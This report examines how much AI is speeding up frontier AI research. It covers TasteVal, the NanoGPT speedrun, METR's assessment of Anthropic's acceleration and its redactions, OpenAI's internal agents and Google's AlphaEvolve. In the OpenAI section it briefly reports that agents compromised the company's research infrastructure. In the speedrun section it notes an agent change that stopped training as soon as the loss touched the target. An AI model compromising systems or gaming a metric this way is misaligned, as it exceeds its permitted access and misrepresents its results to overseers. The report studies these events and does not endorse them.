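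Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result at a much smaller organisation. She gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Choosing experiments

A developer with few chips has to choose its experiments carefully. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can help with that choice, using eight open-ended problems that resemble research at leading laboratories. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a common AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

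Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight problems, and measured how much experiment compute AI models needed to match the best human score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it would need about 17 chip-hours to match what an expert achieves in 40. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few problems, and its confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average human attempt cost about 30 times as much as a run by the model.

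Jaffe and Sherburn find different trends for compute efficiency and final scores. Compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. One possible explanation is that scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, so a model that does slightly better overall can pass the expert's score much earlier.

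A team without first-rate researchers could gain a lot from a model like this. Suppose a leading lab's researchers get twice as much out of each chip as a follower's. If both labs let the same public model choose their experiments, the leader loses its advantage in skill, but if it has ten times as many chips, it can still run ten times as many experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this case, since they compared models with the best experts rather than weaker teams.

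TasteVal also gives the model a problem to solve, but a research team has to choose its own. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. Fable 5 is not the model that led TasteVal, and *TASTE* covered only safety research, but the results suggest that models are better at running a project than at choosing one.

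### A public record of small improvements

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people and AI agents have worked in public for two years on the same problem, which is to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight H100 chips and reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text, but they can change almost everything else. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

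A METR researcher, with help from a coding agent, sorted the records by how deep each idea was. Shallow changes include updating a software library or adjusting a setting. Moderate ones take expertise, deep ones are new or far from obvious, and breakthroughs are new research that others adopt widely. One breakthrough was Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights that was later used in far larger models. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Because successive speed-ups multiply, deep changes and breakthroughs added a further factor of only about 1.5.

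The METR researcher also sorted the records by whether contestants had imported the technique directly from a paper or software library, adapted it or invented it. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, but a third of the later ones were, as contestants caught up with published research and then had to come up with their own ideas.

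In a later analysis, METR estimated that a change the contestants invented took about eight times as much effort as one they borrowed from other researchers, for the same gain. A 1% speed-up cost around $200 of the contestants' time up to about the 19th record, and around $2,500 after that. The $200 figure leaves out the cost of developing the borrowed techniques. A developer that copies the leading AI companies similarly avoids that cost. But those companies publish less of their work than the researchers whose ideas the contestants borrowed, so following a secretive company would be more expensive.

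The official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records. Specialist teams built all four systems for this kind of research.

| Record | Agent and its developer | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge, from Hiverge AI | Better division of training across chips; a control on shortcut connections between layers |
| 60 | Locus, from Intology | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one program on the chip |
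| 69 | Aster, from Aster Lab | More efficient use of the chip's memory |
| 72 | Station, from Dualverse AI | A higher minimum for the size of weight adjustments; a training schedule that uses short sequences |

Station also found that the software had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR classed all four records as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. Such agents may therefore be more useful for catching up than for getting ahead, but four records are too few to establish this, and a random handful of recent human records would be classed much the same way. Each agent shares credit with a person, and nobody has disclosed how much that person guided it, how much compute it used or how many attempts failed.

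### Putting a price on an agent's work

METR addressed some of these gaps in July 2026 by running agents on the speedrun itself and recording what they spent. It summarised the results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. For example, if an agent speeds training up by 1% for its first $500 and then finds nothing more, and a person needs $2,500 for the same 1%, the expenditure horizon is $2,500. The agent would be the better choice on a budget of $1,000 but not on one of $10,000.

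To calculate the horizon, METR converted its estimate that people need about 16 hours for each 1% into a dollar cost. It based the estimate on two leading contributors' recollections of six records and an AI model's guesses at the effort behind every record. METR multiplied the model's guesses by 1.58 because they were lower than the contributors' figures. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

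METR then started each of six models from record 78 and let it spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own operation and on experiments. The horizon is the largest budget E at which

agent's speed-up in percent = E / $2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 reached that point at $3,300, with a speed-up of about 1.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached it at $2,300, with a speed-up of about 0.9%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make gains, but these were random variation in training times and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

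The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He especially liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how training data reaches the chips. But he described most of the work as fiddling with settings, and he would have rejected several changes that worked only for this exact target, including one that stopped training as soon as the loss first touched 3.28.

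METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of time into the speedrun, so agents that are worth using only up to about $3,000 of spending had made little difference to it. The measure leaves out people working with agents, who might do much better than either alone. Newer models have also overtaken the ones METR tested. If future agents are cheaper than people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon.

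A small team that relies on agents to make up for missing know-how may need more chips than it did before. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. Contestants often tried things out on a single chip, while METR's agents had 32 available at all times. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, though METR thinks its setup wasted much of that compute.

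Even with cheap computing and open entry, success in the contest was concentrated among a few very skilled people. Ten of the 38 contributors to date account for 90% of the total speed-up.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of these tests use small models or short tasks. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, while many current models have hundreds of billions. METR's analysis of the speedrun cites research that found the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with model size. A contest on a small model can therefore reward ideas that don't help large models and miss the most important ones. Some ideas, such as Muon, do transfer to larger models, but nobody could be sure of that until someone tried them at scale.

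METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before they learn how well a pretraining method works in a frontier model. An agent that can test its ideas in two minutes has a great advantage on the speedrun, but not when each test takes weeks. Small tests should be a better guide to post-training and efficient serving than to pretraining, since developers can often check improvements in those areas quickly.

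Some answers may also have been in the agents' training data, because improvements to the speedrun are public. When METR started agents from a much older record, it found signs that they had learned about later records. It started its main runs from a recent record to reduce this problem. But other agents had already contributed to that version of the code, so there may have been fewer easy improvements left to find.

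### How to test whether AI lowers barriers

Measurements of an agent's skill, however accurate, don't show who gains most from using it, so they can't establish whether AI lowers barriers to building frontier systems. Testing whether AI lets newcomers catch up requires comparing how much it helps teams that have trained large models with how much it helps teams that have not. None of these experiments makes that comparison. METR's trials measured how much AI helps experienced developers, and TasteVal measured how models compare with experts.

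A trial could measure that difference directly. It would recruit some teams with experience of training large models and some teams of good software engineers without it. The organisers would randomly give each team either the newest coding agent or one from a year earlier. Every team would start from the same open-weight model and try to reach a set score on hidden tests. As in METR's pilot, nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would measure only the effect of a year's progress in AI tools, not their whole effect.

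Suppose that, with the older agent, experienced teams need 100 hours to reach the score and inexperienced teams need 400. The newer agent could change this in several ways:

| Effect of the newer agent | Experienced teams | Inexperienced teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 400 hours | 4 |
| Helps both equally | 50 hours | 200 hours | 4 |
| Helps inexperienced teams more | 50 hours | 100 hours | 2 |
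| Helps experienced teams more | 25 hours | 200 hours | 8 |

Any help from AI tools lowers the barrier to a given level of capability, but inexperienced teams get closer to experienced ones only if the tools reduce their effort by a larger factor. For example, inexperienced teams might need four times as much effort as experienced teams without AI tools. If the tools halve the effort for both groups, the ratio stays at 4. If they halve it for inexperienced teams but cut it to a quarter for experienced teams, the ratio rises to 8. An experiment that tested only inexperienced teams would find a twofold uplift in both cases.

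The organisers could also randomly vary how many chips each team gets. If the newer agent helped teams with few chips as much as it helped teams with many, that would be evidence that AI labour can replace experiment compute. If only teams with many chips benefited, chips would be the bottleneck. Afterwards, the organisers could apply each team's methods to models ten and a hundred times as large to check whether the gains hold at those sizes.

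Such a trial would cost far more than most studies of uplift. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on LessWrong, estimates that measuring uplift on 50 one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. A trial comparing two levels of experience, two agents and two allotments of chips would have eight combinations. With ten two-person teams per combination, and each person working a 40-hour week at $150 an hour, wages alone would come to $960,000. Teams vary so much that ten per combination might still be too few to detect a modest difference.

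The trial would also understate the leaders' advantage if every team used public models. To avoid this, some of the experienced teams would need an unreleased model, which only an AI company could provide.

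## What has been measured inside leading laboratories

Researchers at leading AI companies already use unreleased models to help build frontier systems, so the companies' records are the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up this work. METR examined many of these records at Anthropic and drew its own conclusions, though Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence METR could share.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

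METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

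The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and records of which employees were responsible for which advances. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so it relied heavily on scores from Anthropic.

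A large acceleration would have been surprising. METR reasoned that, because of diminishing returns and the importance of compute, a company would need a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up much. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

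Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval reflects the scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR changed the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with their scores misleading.

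METR's staff disagreed, but most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, because the AECI consists of tests with answers that are easy to check.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period would have been a quarter higher, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The 1.9 figure could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

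The uncertainty greatly affects estimates of how far behind followers are. Suppose a follower was six months behind Anthropic in October 2025 and kept improving at the old pace. After a year in which Anthropic moved 1.9 times as fast, the follower would need 17 months to match Anthropic's newest model, compared with 10 months if the true figure was 1.3 and 30 if it was 3. But if the follower had also sped up by 1.9 times, its lag would have shrunk to a little over three months. METR studied only one company, so its assessment isn't enough to determine which of these cases is closer to the truth.

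The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's newest internal models are included, so outsiders might not have noticed it. thezvi points out that, from the scores of released models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump with its Mythos model. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher, Infobae explains, because METR added data from models that Anthropic had not released. Three of those models finished training between July and October 2026, so METR's figure depends heavily on a few recent scores.

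### Training compute and the share due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of the company's work. Steady growth in compute would have produced only steady growth in scores, because an ECI score rises by a roughly fixed number of points each time effective compute doubles.

Genewein and colleagues' estimates for the whole field imply that about 45% of yearly progress normally comes from better algorithms and the rest from chips and investment. If the same split applied to Anthropic and its compute grew no faster than before, its algorithms would have had to improve three times as fast as before for its total progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

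A company can find better algorithms sooner by using AI, hiring more researchers, or giving its researchers more compute for experiments. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out training compute as an explanation and found that the interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. It also thinks that AI's share has grown, and that other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

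If Anthropic is moving twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI. That help therefore makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast. This estimate excludes whatever AI was already contributing before October 2025.

The 80% figure is a judgement about causes that no score can confirm, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without the new tools. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

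METR also looked for anything that might halt progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, training compute or experiment compute, or a lack of new algorithms. It found no significant bottleneck, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the finding. The finding on experiment compute is the hardest to apply to followers, because a company with as many chips as Anthropic may have enough for its experiments when a company with a tenth as many does not.

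### What Anthropic had told the public

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company also said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with a less certain, confidential version that METR read. In the confidential version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used numbers in the same document to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been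 more informative than "less than two".

None of these methods is nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR objected to the wording, which turned an estimate close to a threshold into an assurance that the company was below it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

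The threshold matters because Anthropic's safety commitments depend on how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already reached what its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

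This episode shows that public statements can mislead people who use them to compare laboratories. Anthropic had better data than any outsider and published a summary that gave a true range of the evidence, yet readers of the summary would have underestimated its speed and therefore how far behind its competitors might be.

### What Anthropic withheld, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material was important to METR's findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

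Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions as commercially necessary, also justified them on safety grounds in the statement ETV Bharat published. METR worries that AI progress may become dangerously fast, and McCandlish thinks telling every developer how to speed up would increase that danger. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called the decision a trade-off.

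METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't weigh those interpretations themselves or compare the evidence with what other companies report, so they have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal for such an important question.

Other companies face the same conflict. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information useful for assessing a model's risks may also be valuable intellectual property (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In October, under a separate arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. The company can't veto their findings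 on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, and the design of its models remains off limits.

The redactions are indirect evidence that followers could copy some of Anthropic's know-how. Anthropic evidently believes that a competitor could move faster after reading a few dozen pages about what is driving Anthropic's acceleration. If that is right, part of its advantage consists of facts that a follower could get all at once from a leak or a new employee. Skills that people learn only by running large experiments would be harder to copy, but a company would have less reason to redact a description of them.

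The evidence is weak because Anthropic had other reasons for secrecy. It was preparing to go public, and companies in that position are careful about what they disclose. The length of a redaction also doesn't show how useful the hidden facts are. They might save a competitor months or help only a company that already has tens of thousands of chips.

### What staff say about their own productivity

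Anthropic employees' estimates of AI's effect are far higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

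METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, METR objected that staff answered them with little effort and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. For example, an engineer who writes a program in one hour instead of 12 may then wait two days for chips to run it on.

An earlier, more formal survey also failed to convince METR. Anthropic had used it in a February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also cited its own evidence that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its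 own tests of the model.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI tools, but "productivity" is a vague term. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a more exact meaning. The tools are worth a fourfold gain in labour if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping them and having every technical employee do four hours of unaided work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that the tools are worth that much.

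Greenblatt has suggested a rough formula for turning a gain in labour into a gain in overall research speed:

overall speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a twelvefold gain in labour would make research 3.9 times as fast, above the high end of METR's range. A fourfold gain would make it 2.1 times as fast. Yet in April 2026, a month after Anthropic's staff had given a median estimate of a fourfold gain, the company stated that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace. Either compute matters more than Greenblatt assumes, or the staff overestimated the gain, or they were describing only the part of their work in which AI helps most.

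### An inference from merged code

Records of what people produce avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

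Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. He stresses that the conclusions are his own and that some colleagues disagree. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning and reading results:

U = M^β

U is the uplift in the researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI helps only with code. With M = 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

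More code may add little if the rest of the work can't keep up, so Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
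| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is nearly the same in every row. If other work were a severe bottleneck, researchers would spend little time coding, so AI would have to make coding enormously faster for their code to increase eightfold. They would then have far more time for everything else. If code could easily replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up per hour would be enough. Kwa considers the first row implausible because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

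The result is much more sensitive to β. The simple formula gives an uplift of 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose one half because it was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says the figure is substantially uncertain.

He is also unsure that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, because AI may need more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial of open-source developers in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when using AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, near the middle of that range, the true increase is about 4.4 times instead of eight.

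AI also tends to speed up low-stakes code, such as a quick display for checking one result, more than high-stakes code. Kwa built a second model that accounts for this difference, and it gave an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, or 1.8 to 2.1 after he corrected for wordiness. Researchers may also write code that contributes nothing, because working with AI is fun.

Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code is probably too pessimistic. If AI made the rest of the work just 1.3 times as fast, his simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

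If compute is unchanged, Greenblatt's formula converts an uplift of 2.5 into an overall speed-up of about 1.7. METR's central figures for Anthropic are a doubled pace of progress, with 80% of the increase due to AI, which also implies that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, since both calculations have wide margins of error and Kwa's data end several months before METR's.

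The growth in code also fits METR's view of when AI became the main cause of the acceleration. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and then reached eight times. If AI's contribution followed the same path, something else must have caused much of the acceleration in late 2025.

Other companies could calculate the same figure from their own records. If code per person had also risen eightfold at companies behind the leaders, AI tools would probably be helping both groups. But startups rarely publish such figures, and Anthropic's increase includes work done with models that startups could not yet buy.

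### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that until June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked, equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each researcher on duty.

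The newsletter The Rundown AI cautions that this figure measures how long agents run, regardless of what they achieve. An agent that spends a night on a mistaken idea adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a better algorithm. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more compute by then, so the increase might have happened without agents.

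More useful evidence comes from the tasks that researchers gave to agents. OpenAI used another AI system to sort these tasks by how long they would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July on both easier and harder tasks. Among the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of those the agents completed.

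That need for supervision may be a bigger obstacle for a follower than the price of the agents. Someone has to notice when an agent is going wrong and know how to correct it. A newcomer may have no one who has trained a frontier model, whereas OpenAI has many such people.

Agents seem to replace one kind of expert help. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where those questions have gone. A small laboratory may have no such support teams, so an agent that can repair a broken experiment could be worth more there. But OpenAI's agents have access to its code and internal systems, and an agent can't learn a newcomer's systems from records that don't exist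 yet.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That measure probably understates any help with planning, because a good suggestion can be much shorter than a mediocre program. Still, the finding fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI mainly assists people who have already decided what to do.

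OpenAI's security measures also incidentally showed how valuable its chips are to its researchers. In July it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop.

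OpenAI's researchers had other experiments ready to run, which suggests that compute rather than ideas was limiting their work, even at one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. Agents that propose and write more experiments will lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for compute.

Based on these figures, The Rundown AI sees a possible advantage for frontier companies, which get powerful models early enough to develop new ways of working and can afford to run agents on a large scale. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use costs more than $600 a day. OpenAI's measurements can't show how large the advantage is because they include no comparison with a company that lacks early access. OpenAI expects overall research to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest.

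### Google's AlphaEvolve

Few laboratories have reported what AI-written improvements save once they are in use. Google DeepMind did so in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which describes a coding agent for problems whose solutions a computer can score. Engineers supply a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, the scoring program tests each one, and the system builds on the best versions in later rounds.

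AlphaEvolve produced a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By the time of the announcement, Google had used the rule for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. That calculation is only a small part of training, so total training time fell by 1%, which would save a little over half a day in a two-month run. AlphaEvolve cut the time engineers needed to optimise such a calculation from months to days.

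These gains held at full scale, which tests on small models can't establish. But they were small compared with the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic more than a year later, when researchers were using much stronger models for many more kinds of work.

A smaller company with a similar agent might save the same percentage of its computing, but 0.7% of Google's is a large data centre's worth of work, while 0.7% of a startup's may be less than one machine. The startup also couldn't simply copy Google's results, because AlphaEvolve had fitted the scheduling rule to Google's data centres and the faster calculation to Google's chips. A company with different equipment would have to run its own search.

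## How long research takes to reach users

METR's work at Anthropic measured how fast a company's models improve, but not how long each idea takes to reach users. This research-to-deployment lag has three parts: the time from a method's publication to its use in a large model, from the end of that model's training to its release, and from release to dependable use. AI tools could halve one part without changing the others.

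### From a published method to a large model

The optimiser Muon is a well-documented case because it began in public, in the NanoGPT speedrun. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights after each batch of training text. The adjustment to one layer is a grid of numbers, G, which has the factors

G = U × S × Vᵀ

U and V describe the directions of the change, and S contains its strength in each direction. A few directions are usually far stronger than the rest. Muon sets every strength to 1, which leaves U × Vᵀ, so the network also learns from the weaker directions.

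Muon first appears in the record table of *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, on 4 October 2024, when it helped cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Nobody had yet shown that it would work on large models. Less than five months later, on 24 February 2025, a team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI showed that it did, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025). The team found that it had to add weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, because some of them grew too large over a long run. It also had to rescale the adjustments to different parts of the network. With these changes, Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW, the standard optimiser, to reach the same performance. The team used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters.

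For Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, Moonshot also limited certain internal scores that could grow explosively and derail training. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a run of 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the loss. AIwire (2025) covered the model's release on 14 July 2025, a little over nine months after Muon's first record. Later that month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.5, which was also trained with Muon.

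The speedrun could not have revealed that Muon needed weight decay. On the contest's tiny model, weight decay did more harm than good, according to varunneal, a contributor. People with eight chips could invent Muon, but it took a developer with many more to discover that it needed weight decay.

Researchers kept testing Muon long after these models were released. Shah, Polloreno and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, found that Muon works well with larger batches of text than AdamW does. Larger batches let more chips work at once, which shortens training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (July 2026) reported that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. But the researchers got better results when they kept AdamW for one component of the smaller model, so a team with an unusual design can't assume that Muon will work throughout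 its network.

Teams that rely on shared software may wait longer than Moonshot did. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI library, developers were still building full support for Muon after GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, had been trained with it.

Muon, a method for training neural networks, went from introduction to use in a very large model somewhat faster than two older methods, rotary embeddings and SwiGLU. Rotary embeddings help a model keep track of word order, and SwiGLU is a change to a network's internal layers. Google used both in PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters.

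| Method | First published | Very large model that used it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 |
| Rotary embeddings | April 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 12 |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 |

Three cases don't establish a trend, especially since all three methods succeeded and many others never reach a large model. The starting date is also debatable. NVIDIA notes that researchers had used related optimisers, such as Shampoo, for at least a decade before this family of methods did well in leading language models. Muon's path took more than ten years if it is counted from that earlier work. The end date depends on which developers publish their methods. Moonshot described its methods openly, but a closed developer could have adopted Muon earlier, or not at all, without outsiders knowing.

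### From finished training to release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing the model and improving its behaviour before releasing it on 14 March 2023.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives newer dates. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training on three unreleased models in 2026: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October, to use METR's names. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 had been finished for three to four months, Model 3 for one to three, and Model 4 for about two at most. These are minimum waits for release, because METR listed all three models as unreleased.

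Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later. It is unclear from the codenames whether it was one of the three. If it was Model 2, the wait was between 14 and 19 weeks; if it was Model 4, it was at most ten weeks. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released, so the wait can't be measured for every finished model.

These waits look shorter than GPT-4's, but the comparison is weak because they may be measured from a later point. GPT-4's seven months included work on its behaviour after the main training run, and Anthropic's completion dates may come after some of the equivalent work on its models.

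The release date can also be ambiguous. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted it to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The lag was shorter for those organisations than for everyone else, so any measurement of it has to specify whose access counts.

A developer's staff can use a model before its release, so extra months of testing could both delay public use and lengthen the leading developer's head start.

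### What release dates can show

The three best-known American developers don't usually publish when a model finished training, so outsiders often look at the time between releases instead. This table lists major new models from 2024 to 2026.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 13 |
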